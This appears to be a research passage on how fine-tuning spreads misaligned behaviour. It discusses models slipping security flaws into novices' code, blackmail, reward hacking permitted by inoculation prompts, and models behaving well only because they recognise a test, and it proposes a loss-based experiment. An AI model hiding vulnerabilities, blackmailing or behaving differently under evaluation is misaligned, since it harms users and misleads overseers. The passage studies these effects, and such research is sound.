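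Another part of the explanation may be how much an example changes the model's predictions about the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in about 78 percent of the dilemmas before any of this training, so another example of good behavior leaves little to correct. An ordinary assistant almost never slips security flaws into a novice's code, so each example of that departs sharply from the model's predictions. This would help explain why bad behavior can spread from a few thousand examples while good behavior stays narrow. But the two kinds of data also differ in many other ways, and nobody has compared good and bad examples that are equally unexpected.

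Whether training can separate behaviors also depends on what the trained behavior implies about the assistant's character. A model might avoid blackmail because it objects to it, didn't notice the opportunity or recognized the test. A reply that explains why blackmail is wrong makes some of these explanations less likely. Similarly, permission to hack provides an innocent explanation for hacking. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well when pretraining has tied a behavior more tightly to bad character. Hitler's persona was the hardest to contain in their experiments and false trivia the easiest, which fits this suggestion, but the experiments also differed in their data and instructions.

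However, training answers can cause misalignment even when they were written without bad intentions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular answers to the same questions, but even the popular ones caused some. All the data sets that Vetter and colleagues knew of had answers written by language models, so this result also shows that human-written answers can cause the effect. Good answers from chemists presumably show little malice, so something else, such as partial loss of the earlier safety training, probably contributed.

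Training spreads more to other behaviors when the examples don't show where the trained behavior should stop. Examples of insecure code or bad medical advice don't show this on their own. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, adding ordinary conversations to show those limits mattered more than choosing especially informative conversations.

Their method of selecting conversations could still help test why good behavior spreads. It measures how much better an aligned model predicts a reply than misaligned models do. If the aligned model's loss is 0.02 lower per token, it is *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely to produce a given 100-token reply. Researchers could score examples of good behavior before training, then fine-tune one copy of a model on high-scoring replies and another on low-scoring replies to the same prompts. If the first copy improved more on unrelated audits, what the replies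 show about character would explain the spread better than their subject does. If both improved equally, the reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' examples must help in some other way.
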